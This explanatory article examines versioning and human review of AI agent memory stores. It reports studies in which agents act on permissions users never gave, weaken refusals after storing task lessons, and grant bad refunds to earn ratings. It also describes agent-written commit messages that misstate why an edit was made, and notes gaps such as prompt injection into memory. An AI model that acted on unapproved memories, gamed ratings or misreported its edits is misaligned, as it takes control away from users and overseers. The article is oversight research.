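# Versioning, Diffing and Human Review of Agent Memory Stores

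## What agent memory holds and why people want to version it

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop with tools. The model receives a task as text and writes an action, such as a folder search or a command to run. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the loop repeats until the model stops. Many agents now also keep written notes between sessions, such as facts about the job, the wishes of the people they work for, lessons from earlier mistakes, and sometimes a description of themselves. Some developers and researchers want to manage these notes the way programmers manage source code. Each change would be recorded in a permanent history, and people could compare versions, approve or reject changes, and undo bad edits.

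An agent's stored notes matter because they affect what it does next and because it writes many of them itself. A single edit may change only one number. A person reading such edits one at a time over months might not notice that the agent's goals have gradually changed, and this is the hard problem for the proposal.

### Why a session starts blank

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Beyond its training, the model can draw only on the text in its context window, which is limited in size, and that text is lost when the session ends. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for a service that hosts agents built on the company's Claude models, states that each session starts with a fresh context by default, without anything the agent learned in the previous one. An agent that learns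 on Monday that the tests need a particular database will have to rediscover this on Tuesday.

The usual remedy is a memory store, the files or database records that an agent keeps between sessions and reads back into its context. Each addressable item in it, whether a file or a single stated fact, is called an entry. The model itself does not change. The definition of memory in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also excludes changes to the parameters, knowledge that the model picks up within one conversation, and compaction (the summary an agent writes of its older turns when the context window fills up). This account of the definition comes from a Chinese report on the piece, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026).

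Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives an example in which a user asks for help with a customer's support ticket. The model first issues a command to view its memory directory, as a standing instruction in its prompt requires. The developer's application returns a list of two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies. The model requests the guidelines, and the application adds their text to the context with line numbers. The model reads this text in the same way as the user's request and uses it to draft a reply.

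Other designs load some memory without waiting for the model to request it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a memory index, whichever limit comes first, at the start of every conversation. It leaves longer notes on disk until the model opens them. *MemFS*, the memory system from Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, loads every file from the top level of the memory folder into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads on every turn.

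Storing a note does not guarantee that the model sees it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a benchmark but selected only six entries before seeing each task. Those six included the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put the arrangement into symbols. Slightly simplified, the agent's action at step $t$ is

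$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q}), \qquad m_t = R(\mathcal{M}_t, o_t, \mathcal{Q}),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, $o_t$ is what it observes, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task, and $m_t$ is whatever the retrieval step $R$ has pulled out of the store $\mathcal{M}_t$. The store influences the action only through $m_t$. Two further operations change the store itself. One forms new entries out of what has just happened. The other reworks entries that are already there, for instance by merging duplicates or settling contradictions. A pass in which a model merges, rewrites or deletes existing entries is a consolidation, and it often runs in the background with no person present.

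### Four kinds of entry

Take an invented agent that does the purchasing for a small office. After a few months its memory file might look like this:

```
1  The office has 40 staff and closes at 18:00.
2  Priya wants summaries of one page or less.
3  Get a second quote before ordering anything over £500.
4  Phone Hallam Paper if a delivery is late; they ignore email.
5  I am the purchasing assistant. I keep costs down and ask before I spend.
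```

Line 1 is a fact. Line 2 is a preference, meaning something a particular person wants. Lines 3 and 4 are lessons about how to act in future, drawn from the agent's past work (say, an overpriced printer and a delivery that never arrived). Line 5 is a self-description, where the agent states its own role, character, values or history.

The kinds of content in an agent's memory overlap. A preference works as an instruction once the agent acts on it. Claude Code sorts its notes into user, feedback, project and reference, and it files both a user's corrections and the approaches a user has confirmed under feedback.

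Researchers mostly sort memory in other ways. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the default scheme comes from cognitive psychology by way of a framework called CoALA. It separates working memory (what is in context now) from episodic memory (dated past events), semantic memory (facts about the world) and procedural memory (skills and behaviours). Hu and colleagues instead divide memory into factual, experiential and working memory. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) explains that factual memory here includes user profiles as well as facts about the world, and experiential memory includes strategies the agent has distilled from past attempts. Under this division, the headcount and Priya's taste in summaries are both factual memory, while the two purchasing rules are experiential memory.

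Line 5 does not clearly fit either scheme. This gap matters to anyone who worries about what an agent pursues, because working products do store self-descriptions. Letta's sample memory folder contains a file called persona.md, described as "Who I am, what I value, and how I approach working with people." The model reads this file on every turn, and the agent can edit it.

Lessons may become a larger share of what agents store. In an Anthropic experiment that Lorica summarises, an older model saved 413 memory files, while a newer one kept about ten and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out information it could see anyway. One experiment is weak evidence for a trend, but if the trend holds, a person reviewing a better agent's memory will have less to read, and more of it will direct the agent's behaviour.

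### Source control on a five-line file

Source control is software that records the history of a set of files, and most programmers use a system called git. A commit saves the state of the files at one moment, with the time, the author and a short message. In agent memory, a version is a saved, unchangeable record of an entry or a store, and a snapshot is a version that covers the whole store.

Suppose the purchasing agent commits its five lines on Monday, edits two of them on Tuesday and commits again. A diff lists the differences between two versions, with a minus sign before text that went and a plus sign before text that came in:

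```
- 1  The office has 40 staff and closes at 18:00.
+ 1  The office has 43 staff and closes at 18:00.
- 3  Get a second quote before ordering anything over £500.
+ 3  Get a second quote before ordering anything over £800.
```

The three untouched lines drop out, which is why diffs are quick to read. The two edits also look much the same on the page. Each swaps one number for another, but the first updates a headcount and the second lets the agent place orders of up to £800 on a single quote. (The edit command in Anthropic's memory tool already has the shape of a diff. It gives the old text and its replacement, and in the documentation's example a favourite colour goes from blue to green.)

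A branch is a second line of history that starts from an existing commit. The office's agent could try new supplier rules on a branch without changing the main file. A merge then brings the branch's changes into the main line. If the agent has changed the threshold in line 3 to £800 on the branch and Priya has changed it to £300 in the main file, git cannot choose between them, so it reports a conflict for someone to resolve. Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan (2026), in *GitOfThoughts*, merged the memories of separate agents this way. Contradictory lessons they had planted came up as merge conflicts, whereas joining the memories end to end kept both lessons without warning.

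To revert is to undo a change. Git's revert command adds a new commit that cancels one earlier commit and leaves everything since then in place. Rollback, the usual term in agent memory, means restoring an entry or a store to an earlier version. If the agent learned something useful on Wednesday, reverting Tuesday's commit keeps it, while rolling the store back to Monday's snapshot discards it.

### What an ordinary store lacks

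In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observe that a typical agent either adds to its long-term memory or overwrites it, and that it is then hard to trace how an entry came about or to undo it. Mistakes accumulate, and old facts remain alongside newer ones that contradict them. Their system saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write and moves a pointer to it, and every later read uses only the version the pointer marks.

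Attackers are another reason to version agent memory. An agent that reads web pages or other people's documents may encounter a prompt injection, which is text written to pass as an instruction. Anthropic warns that if the injection writes to the memory store, later sessions read the planted text as trusted memory.

Some of the demand comes from frustration with unreviewed memories. According to Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review*, the company's coding agents used to generate memories automatically, and users had to open the raw file periodically to check them. Low-quality entries accumulated, so the company added a step where users decide which ones to keep.

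In *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, Guo (2026) argues that a coding agent's memory belongs in the same repository as the code. He objects that other systems leave the model "judging its own homework" when it decides what to remember. In his system, a session's record can reach the rest of the team only after the code from that session has passed human review and automated tests and joined the main branch. However, the team has by then reviewed mainly the code, and the record is shared along with it.

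The evidence so far doesn't show that versioning memory makes an agent better at its job. Shekar and colleagues gave a small model 500 mathematics problems and compared several kinds of store. It got 66.6% right with no memory and 65.8% with a git store, a difference well within the noise. On a separate set of science questions, git showed a gain of 15 percentage points in a first trial of 40 questions, but only one point when they repeated the trial with 98. Their models were small and the stores held solved problems and lessons from them, so the results are weak evidence about an office agent's rules and preferences. But they do suggest that the reasons to use git are audit and history, which are also the reasons Shekar and colleagues give.

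Some products already version agent memory. Letta keeps each agent's memory in a git repository, Anthropic's memory stores save a new version at every change, and small tools such as agmem copy git's commands.

### The argument in five premises

The argument's conclusion is that people who review the changes to an agent's memory can keep control of what the agent pursues. It turns on the notion of a goal-relevant change, a memory edit that alters which outcomes the agent pursues, which limits it respects or whose approval it seeks. Tuesday's edit to line 3 is one, because it loosens a limit. To get to the conclusion, all five of these have to hold:

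1. The history records every change. The agent, its users and any background consolidation all write to the store, and each write has to leave a version behind. This is false if anything can alter what the model reads from memory without leaving a version, or if the system deletes versions before anyone has looked at them.

2. A diff makes the change visible. A reviewer should be able to see what went and what came in without rereading the whole store. This is false if the change that matters disappears among others, as it might when a consolidation rewords nearly every line at once.

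3. A person who reads the diff recognises a goal-relevant change. Seeing that 500 has become 800 is only the start; the reviewer also has to see that the agent now spends more freely. The difficult case is drift, a change that builds up over many edits, each of them small: the threshold goes to £550 in March for a sensible reason, to £620 in April for another, and no one ever reads a diff in which £500 turns into £2,000. This is false if reviewers with the changes in front of them approve them without grasping what they do to the agent's aims. The history would still help an investigator afterwards, but nobody would have stopped the change.

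4. The text of memory predicts the agent's behaviour. Reviewers read sentences, while what they care about is conduct, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the model treats its memory files as "context, not enforced configuration". This is false if the agent often ignores its entries, or acts on them in ways that a careful reader would not expect.

5. Restoring an old version removes the effect. Putting line 3 back to £500 should give the office back the agent it had on Monday. This is false if the effect has already left the store, for example in an order the agent has placed or in a copy of the entry somewhere else. Su and colleagues restrict their own rollback accordingly: it restores the agent's memory and does not attempt to undo what the agent has done in outside systems.

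## Which memory edits change what an agent pursues

To catch goal-relevant changes, a reviewer needs a way to tell them from other edits. The working definition, a change to the agent's outcomes, limits or approvals, is too loose because almost any edit alters something the agent does. If an edit raises the headcount from 40 to 43, the purchasing agent orders three more chairs, but its aims stay the same.

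### A test for goal relevance

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the store before an edit and $\mathcal{M}'$ the store after it. Give the agent the same task $\mathcal{Q}$ and the same observation $o$ with each. The edit affects behaviour if, for at least one task the agent might get,

$$\pi(o, R(\mathcal{M}, o, \mathcal{Q}), \mathcal{Q}) \neq \pi(o, R(\mathcal{M}', o, \mathcal{Q}), \mathcal{Q}).$$

Models vary from run to run, so each side of the comparison is represented by the probabilities of the possible actions. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting drift in agent memory, uses the same kind of comparison to measure how neutralising one memory changes the agent's course of action while the task and context stay fixed. Checking for suspicious wording is a poor substitute, because several memories often appear alongside the same bad action and only one of them may have caused it. However, running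 this comparison for every memory takes too long while an agent is working.

The headcount edit also passes this test, so the definition needs a second condition. An edit is goal-relevant if the difference lies in outcomes, limits or approvals and would remain after someone told the agent the relevant facts about the world. Those facts don't include what people want or have allowed, and the last hard case below shows why.

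A factual error fails the second condition. If the headcount of 43 is wrong, putting the right number in the task makes both versions of the agent order the same chairs. A stale entry fails it too. If Hallam Paper has started answering email since the agent noted that they ignore it, an agent that learns this will email them. But no factual correction will make an agent with a £500 threshold act like one with an £800 threshold. Even if it knows every price in the country, the agent will place a £700 order on a single quote under the new £800 threshold but not under the old £500 one.

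A change of style alters the form of the agent's work and nothing else. Priya's summaries might shrink from one page to half a page while the agent buys the same things under the same limits. (If the shorter summaries leave out overspending, the change is more than style, because Priya can't object to what she never sees.)

An edit's goal relevance is also separate from its importance and legitimacy. A wrong bank account number could cost the office far more than a looser rule on quotes, but it is an error that doesn't change what the agent pursues. If Priya raised the threshold herself, the change is both goal-relevant and legitimate.

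### Five hard cases

Suppose these edits turn up in the purchasing agent's history:

```
A raised limit
- Get a second quote before ordering anything over £500.
+ Get a second quote before ordering anything over £800.

A new preference
+ Priya prefers speed.

A deleted caveat
- Reorder toner without asking, but only for the second-floor printer.
+ Reorder toner without asking.

An edit can make a narrow lesson general, for example by replacing "Skip the second quote for Hallam Paper toner; nobody else stocks it" with "Skip the second quote when a supplier is reliable."

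A fact that implies a permission
+ Finance paid for the £900 desk without asking for a second quote.
```

Tuesday's edit, which raised the limit from £500 to £800, counts as a change to what the agent pursues, whatever the reason for it. If prices had risen by 60%, £800 would buy what £500 used to and the edit might well be right, but someone should still decide whether it is.

"Priya prefers speed" is harder to classify because it has no scope. It could refer to how quickly the agent replies, which is a matter of style, or to deliveries, where speed competes with keeping costs down and so changes which outcomes the agent pursues. The agent might also take it as a reason to skip the second quote. Because a reviewer can't tell from the text which of these will happen, a careful one would treat the entry as goal-relevant until someone adds a scope.

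Deleting the caveat loosens a limit without adding any text. The deletion looks like tidying in a diff, and a consolidation that shortens entries could easily cause it.

The original toner lesson included its reason, which was that nobody else stocks the product. The general version drops that reason and leaves the agent to decide who is reliable. Some generalisations don't do this. If "phone Hallam Paper if a delivery is late" becomes "phone suppliers if a delivery is late", the office spends some more time on the phone. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says that agents routinely turn feedback and successful runs into reusable strategies, and that the safety problem begins where this changes things such as a lesson's provenance, authority or scope.

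The line about the desk is true and contains no instruction, but an agent that reads it before placing an £850 order could conclude that finance doesn't mind a missing quote. Telling the agent that finance overlooked the missing quote would remove the effect, so under a test that allowed every factual correction, this entry would be in the same category as the headcount. The correction must therefore leave out facts about what people want and allow. The entry counts as a change to what the agent pursues because it changes whose approval the agent seeks.

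### Personal habits in professional tool settings

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether a preference like Priya's affects work where it shouldn't apply. They wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent must call a professional tool and choose its settings. The scenarios cover five personal traits, such as impatience and thrift, and seven fields, including healthcare and finance. In one, the user wants to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, and the agent's memory records that the user skims novels.

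Each scenario ran five times with no memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones. The neutral memories were mundane personal details of about the same length. A fixed set of rules then compared the tool settings with those from the runs without memory. If $P^*$ is the set of settings that matter for the task and $D$ the set that moved to a worse value, the degradation rate is

$$r = \frac{|D|}{|P^*|}.$$

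In one pair of runs of the catalogue merge, the biased agent changed the validation setting from "comprehensive" to "quick" and the duplicate search from "deep" to "fuzzy", but left the rollback snapshot on. Two of the three settings got worse, so $r = 2/3$.

Across eight models, the newest from March 2026, average degradation was between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased memories and between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral ones. In the impatience scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0.07 to 0.88 when only a quarter of its memories were biased, though GPT-5.4 responded more gradually.

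Some of the effect comes from shared vocabulary, as when a memory and a tool setting both contain the word "quick". Dabas and colleagues tested this by moving each set of memories to a different scenario that shared no words with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. They also found that, at least in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, a remark about someone's private life worked as an instruction. Biased memories shifted the model's internal activations in the same direction as an explicit order to be hasty or frugal, and reversing that shift restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 drifted calls.

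A reviewer reading a diff would find nothing to object to in a new line about skimming novels, and whether that line matters depends on which tools the agent has. The same study scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 whose settings looked susceptible to drift. In a follow-up test, the researchers induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and in only 3 of 50 unflagged ones. One of the settings that drifted controls whether a code project is private or public. An entry that was harmless when a reviewer approved it could therefore begin to affect what the agent pursues when someone connects a new tool.

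Memory software can make the problem worse. The drift persisted when the preferences came up in conversation and one of three common memory frameworks selected what to store. The frameworks often dropped the personal context of a preference and stored it as a general directive, so a store could realistically contain "prefers speed" with nothing about where it applies.

The two defences in the study helped only partly. With a system prompt instructing it to sort its memories by relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones, GPT-5.4's degradation rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still above the 0.07 measured with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, but the benchmark clearly separates private life from work. On 50 cases where the two overlap, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones.

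### Suggestions the user never accepted

The memories in that benchmark were at least true of the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks at entries that record a permission nobody gave. In its test conversations, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, for example that it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user agrees in one version, and in another changes the subject to ask how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks, and the agent should accept directly only if the user had agreed.

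The researchers replayed such histories, each 18 sessions long, through two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and inspected what each agent had stored. Of the ignored proposals that entered memory, the agents recorded 86 to 100% as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

OpenJarvis and Hermes both tend to record a proposal as something the user wants when they write it to memory. OpenJarvis extracts facts about the user after every turn, and its format has no place to record who proposed an arrangement or whether anyone accepted it. Hermes runs a background review after each session and writes to its user notes, general notes and skill files. In a related experiment with a memory library called LangMem, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem stored a preference for author-narrated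 audiobooks, and agents running on four different models all followed it in a later purchase without checking.

The 86 to 100% range covers only the proposals that the agents stored. Hermes stored 65% of the ignored proposals when it ran on a Qwen model and 22% when it ran on a DeepSeek model. Multiplying the storage rate for each combination of agent and model by its rate from the 86 to 100% range suggests that about 19% to 63% of all ignored proposals became false facts.

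The effect on conduct was smaller. Switching memory on raised the share of ignored proposals that the agents carried out by 4 to 14 percentage points. Memory also had a benefit, reducing needless requests for confirmation by 6 to 24 points.

Bad storage explains only part of the problem. In one case, the user ignored the assistant's offer to send market reports to clients without sign-off. All four models later sent a report unasked, even with the full conversation in context. The models also had trouble with explicit limits. When one user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only", three of the four models also set it up for a call with the user's editor. OpenJarvis would often have lost that restriction anyway, because it preserved the scope of only 4 to 11% of the limited agreements it stored.

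The closest test of a single memory edit involves a campsite booking. The assistant had once suggested booking campsites automatically, and the user never accepted. When a campsite with a $95 non-refundable deposit became available, three models asked before booking. After the researchers added the text of the old suggestion to memory, all three booked it. After they added that the user had not accepted the suggestion, two of the three went back to asking.

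A version history would not by itself reveal that an entry records a proposal as an agreement, because the error is already in the first version. A reviewer would have to compare the entry with the original conversation, or be the user and remember it. Storing the status of each arrangement helps. Chen and colleagues added a ledger of who had proposed and accepted what, along with a check before consequential actions. With LangMem and a Qwen model, these changes cut unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%.

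### Lessons from ordinary work

Agents also store lessons from tasks that went well. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report an early experiment on these lessons in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, which uses "misevolution" to mean an agent's self-improvement going wrong in unintended ways. A coding agent worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. Without them, it refused 99.4% of the requests and complied successfully with 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and complied successfully with 20.6%, and the remaining quarter were neither refusals nor successes. When told to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, the agent still refused only 66.9%.

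In a second experiment, the same researchers simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got worse. Shortly before the decline, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. As in the £900 desk example, the agent took a true record of something that went well as a guide to what it should do. But one simulated run with ten test queries is weak evidence for how suddenly such changes usually happen.

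The coding result also left open the possibility that any long text in the context might weaken a model's refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones in web browsing and a simulated household. Unsafe behaviour rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On one set of harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they accumulated memories. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, which shows that the content of the memories caused the increase.

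Most of these memories were procedures for completing a task, such as opening a container and placing an object inside, and did not cover when to stop. Memories of refusing harmful requests counteracted the effect, but the agent then also completed fewer harmless tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also found that unsafe behaviour increased with the number of memories the agent retrieved at once, though each memory looked harmless. A reviewer could test each edit for goal relevance, approve them all, and end up with an agent that refuses less than before. The test therefore has to apply to a series of edits as well as to a single one, with $\mathcal{M}$ as the store before the series and $\mathcal{M}'$ as the store after it.

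Another benchmark, *MemEvoBench* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It uses memory stores that are already flawed, and removing the memory substantially reduced unsafe responses.

### How often it happens without an experimenter

All of this evidence comes from tests designed to find a problem, and most memory edits in daily use are probably harmless. The best support for that view is *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026), which traced individual memories through 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents with three memory systems. Most of the entries that reached the agent were irrelevant to the task, and the agent left 51 to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. The entries it acted on helped far more often than they misdirected it. Agents used memories harmfully in 16 runs and still solved the task in five of those.

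This is reassuring about ordinary coding work, but it is weaker evidence about goals. The researchers judged whether a memory helped or hindered the agent in fixing a bug, and fixing a bug in a test environment offers few chances to overspend or skip an approval. The finding that agents ignore much of their memory also counts against the review proposal in one respect, because if most entries never influence the agent, reviewers will spend most of their time on text that doesn't matter.

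The tool-drift figures are a worst case. A model rewrote each scenario up to three times to produce as much drift as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective version. One round of rewriting raised the average drift score from 1.86 to 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5. Dabas and colleagues say they measured susceptibility, not prevalence, and call the rate of drift in ordinary deployments an open problem. Much of the misevolution work also tests agents on deliberately harmful requests, which most office assistants will seldom receive.

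The objection is weaker against the finding on ignored proposals, because that experiment needed no adversarial wording. The user only had to change the subject, and the agents' own memory software produced the result.

None of these experiments followed agents in real use, so it remains unknown how often memory edits change what a deployed agent pursues. Security research offers little evidence on this either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested threats that build up across sessions.

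Chen and colleagues sampled about 1,800 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, and identified 395 proposals by the assistant about how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7.3% of them and ignored 24.3%. For another 41.3%, users carried on with the proposed activity without agreeing to it, which leaves even a careful reader unsure whether a standing arrangement exists. Because these are chat logs, they can't show whether an agent with a memory would have stored the 96 ignored proposals or acted on them later.

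## Version histories: what is recorded and for how long

Premise 1 requires that every change be saved as a version and that each version be kept until someone looks at it. Products that offer a version history differ in what they save and how long they keep it.

### The choices behind a history

A version history can record each entry's changes separately or save snapshots of the whole store. If the office's purchasing agent keeps a separate history for each line, Priya can look at line 3's history to see every value the quote threshold has had. But to see the agent's whole memory as of Monday, she would have to combine the histories of all five lines. A snapshot from Monday would show it directly. She may need the whole memory because a looser threshold matters more if "ask before I spend" disappeared from the self-description in the same week.

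The designer also decides whom to record as the author of each change. If the agent, its users and a background consolidation process all appear under the same name, a reviewer can't tell whether a lesson is one the agent drew from its work or one the consolidation process reworded.

Another choice is whether to keep the source of a change, such as the conversation in which Priya talked about quotes. Without it, a reviewer can't check whether the new entry is accurate and could miss errors like the false agreements that Chen and colleagues found in agents' memories.

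The last choices are how long to keep versions and whether anyone can erase them. Privacy conflicts with auditing here. A permanent history preserves a leaked password or a home address, but if people can edit the history, they can also remove the evidence of a bad change.

### A repository that the agent commits to

The change to line 3, from £500 to £800, leaves a different record in each of three current systems.

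In MemFS, the store is a folder of Markdown files (plain text with light formatting marks) in the agent's git repository. The agent edits a local copy with ordinary file tools. It opens the file, changes the figure, commits the change with a message, and pushes (sends) the commit to the copy that Letta hosts. The edit becomes part of the agent's memory on other computers only after this push.

Each commit is a snapshot of the whole folder, and git can also list the history of any one file. The history includes moves between folders, which matter here because only top-level files reach the model on every turn. Moving the purchasing rules into a subfolder would leave their text unchanged, but they would no longer reach the model on every turn.

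Background subagents, which are additional model runs, also write to the repository. They review recent conversations and update memory in a process called dreaming. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* explains that this can happen after a set number of user messages or when the context window is compacted. Each subagent has its own worktree, a separate working copy of the same repository, so it can write while the main agent carries on. According to Letta's June 2026 documentation, a subagent that reviews conversations automatically merges its changes back into the history when it finishes, without anyone having to approve them.

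The weak point is that the agent has to make the commits, though the software occasionally reminds it to commit outstanding changes. According to the June documentation, an edit takes effect only once the agent commits it, but the agent reads its subfolders straight from the local copy, so it could probably act on uncommitted text there. Several edits can also end up in one commit. If the agent raises the threshold from £500 to £900 in the morning, lowers it to £800 in the afternoon and then commits, the history goes from £500 to £800, with no record of the £900 threshold it used for any orders in between.

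Git also lets anyone with write access replace old commits and force-push the new history to the hosted copy. A server can refuse forced pushes, but the MemFS page doesn't state whether this one does. An agent that runs only on the user's machine has no hosted copy, so the user is responsible for backing up its memory.

### One version for every saved change

Anthropic's memory stores record versions automatically, so the agent doesn't have to commit anything. A store holds up to 10,000 text documents, which the agent sees as files in a directory. When the agent saves a changed file, the service creates a version containing the full text, the file's path, the time, the identity of the writer and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text). Saving a file without changing it creates no version.

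Each version covers a single entry, but Anthropic's programming library can list the versions for a whole store and filter them by date. A program could therefore rebuild the store as it stood at the start of Monday by taking the newest version of each entry from before that day, provided those versions still exist.

Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of author: an agent's session, a human user, an API key (the credential a program uses to call the service) and a service account (an identity for an automated program). When an agent makes an edit, the version records the session but not the person or program that started it. A comment in the May 2026 programming library describes attribution as identifying "who made the write, not who is ultimately responsible". An investigator has to look up the session to learn more, and someone may have deleted it by then.

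The service keeps each version for at least 30 days, according to Anthropic's documentation in both June and late November 2026. It keeps recent versions of existing entries for longer, but the documentation doesn't specify how many. An entry that changes twice a year may therefore keep its full history, while one that the agent adjusts every few days can lose its early versions. This can make drift harder to detect, since the original £500 rule may be among the lost versions. Developers who want a longer history have to export it.

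The exception for recent versions doesn't cover deleted entries. If the agent deletes line 3, the old rule and the record of its deletion can both disappear a month later. The June page described the audit trail for deleted entries as complete, and the current page adds that the trail is subject to the retention period.

Redaction deliberately removes the content of an old version, for example after a secret leaks or a user requests deletion. It blanks the text, path, size and hash but keeps the version's author and time, along with the time of the redaction. To redact the current version of a live entry, someone must first replace that version or delete the entry. An auditor can still see that content is missing but, without the hash, can no longer use the history to confirm that a copy saved elsewhere is genuine.

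Deleting a store also deletes its versions. This can happen during routine maintenance, because the service's consolidation writes its results to a new store, and the documentation suggests archiving or deleting the old one afterwards. Archiving makes the old store read-only and is the better choice for anyone who wants to keep its history.

### Statements before and after consolidation

Google's Memory Bank is a memory service for agents that developers build on its cloud platform. A developer's program sends it a conversation, and the service extracts statements worth remembering. It then compares them with the existing memories for the same user or project, and creates, rewrites or deletes memories to fit. As Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* explains, each revision stores the extracted statements beside the consolidated result. For the purchasing agent, the record might look like this:

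```
Previous revision:  Get a second quote before ordering anything over £500.
Extracted:          Priya said one quote was enough for the £750 chairs.
New revision:       Get a second quote before ordering anything over £800.
```

In this invented case, a reviewer can see that the consolidation turned one exception into a general rule, whereas a plain diff would show only the two thresholds.

However, the extracted statement is itself model output, so the consolidated text can repeat any extraction error. Developers can label a revision with an identifier for its source, but they have to supply the label themselves.

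Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists all the fields, and none records an author. A reviewer can sometimes infer whether a change came from a conversation or from a direct edit by a program, because only revisions from conversations contain extracted statements. This wouldn't identify which program or person made the edit.

Revisions last 365 days by default. Developers can change this period or turn revisions off, either for a whole Memory Bank or for a single request. When revisions are off, a change to a memory creates no revision.

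Deleting a memory shortens the period to at most 48 hours. The service adds a revision with empty text, and all the memory's revisions become inaccessible within that time. The consolidation can delete a memory without a person's involvement if new information appears to invalidate it. If it removes the second-quote rule at six on Friday evening, a reviewer who starts on Monday morning will find neither the rule nor any record of it in the service.

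| | MemFS | Claude memory stores | Memory Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of a version | Whole store | One entry | One entry |
| What creates it | The agent's commit | Any change to an entry | Any change, unless revisions are off |
| Author | Git's author field | Session, user, API key or service account | No field |
| Source of the change | Only if the message mentions it | Through the session's transcript | Extracted statements and optional labels |
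| Stated reason | Commit message | No field | No field |
| Lifetime | No expiry in git by default | 30 days, longer for recent versions of live entries | 365 days by default |
| After an entry is deleted | Earlier commits remain | 30 days from the writing of each version | Up to 48 hours |
| Ways to lose history | Rewriting it with git | Redaction, or deleting the store | Switching revisions off, early expiry, or deletion |

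With default settings, all three systems record ordinary edits, so the first half of premise 1 mostly holds. Whether the second half holds depends on how often someone checks the history. To see every deletion, a reviewer would have to check Memory Bank at least every two days and a Claude memory store at least every 30 days, or else copy the versions somewhere safer. MemFS has no such deadline, but it records only what the agent commits.

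### Why the agent made the edit

Even a log with every change in it can leave out the reason. Only git, of the three systems, has a standard place for one, the commit message. When Letta announced its git-backed memory, it promised "informative commit messages" with every change. The agent that makes the edit also writes the message, so a reviewer might see this:

```
Update purchasing threshold to reflect current prices

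- 3  Get a second quote before ordering anything over £500.
+ 3  Get a second quote before ordering anything over £800.
```

The message could give the wrong reason for the edit, even though it sounds reasonable. Suppose Priya had complained about a slow order the day before, and the agent raised the limit so that it could order faster. A reviewer who relied on the message would approve a price adjustment and miss a change in the agent's priorities. This could happen without any intent to mislead, because a model asked to describe an edit can produce a plausible reason from the edit alone. The announcement gives no figures on how often the messages are accurate.

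Programmers who work with coding agents face the same choice between a short explanation and the full record. *Lore* (2026) proposes recording the context of each decision in the commit message, in about a dozen structured lines. It contrasts this with git-ai, which links each line of AI-written code to the whole conversation behind it. That conversation can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) for a single feature. *Lore* recommends the short form because later agents have limited context. The short form also saves human reviewers time, but the full conversation is better evidence.

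Anthropic's design keeps the conversation outside the version, in a transcript that reviewers can find through the session identifier. The transcript includes the agent's reads and writes and remains until someone deletes it. A reviewer who doubts the £800 figure could open the session and find Priya's complaint. Checking every edit this way would take far longer than reading the diffs, so it suits investigations better than routine review.

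### What experiments with git-style memory measured

Researchers have built agents around git's commands, but mostly to see whether the agents do better work. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Git Context Controller*, gave agents four commands. COMMIT saves a milestone, BRANCH opens a separate line of work, MERGE combines two lines, and CONTEXT retrieves earlier records. The agent decides when to use them. A commit takes the agent's recent steps $\mathcal{H}_t$ and the previous summary $S_{t-1}$, and produces a record with three parts:

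$$\text{COMMIT}: (\mathcal{H}_t, S_{t-1}) \mapsto (I_t, S_t, D_t).$$

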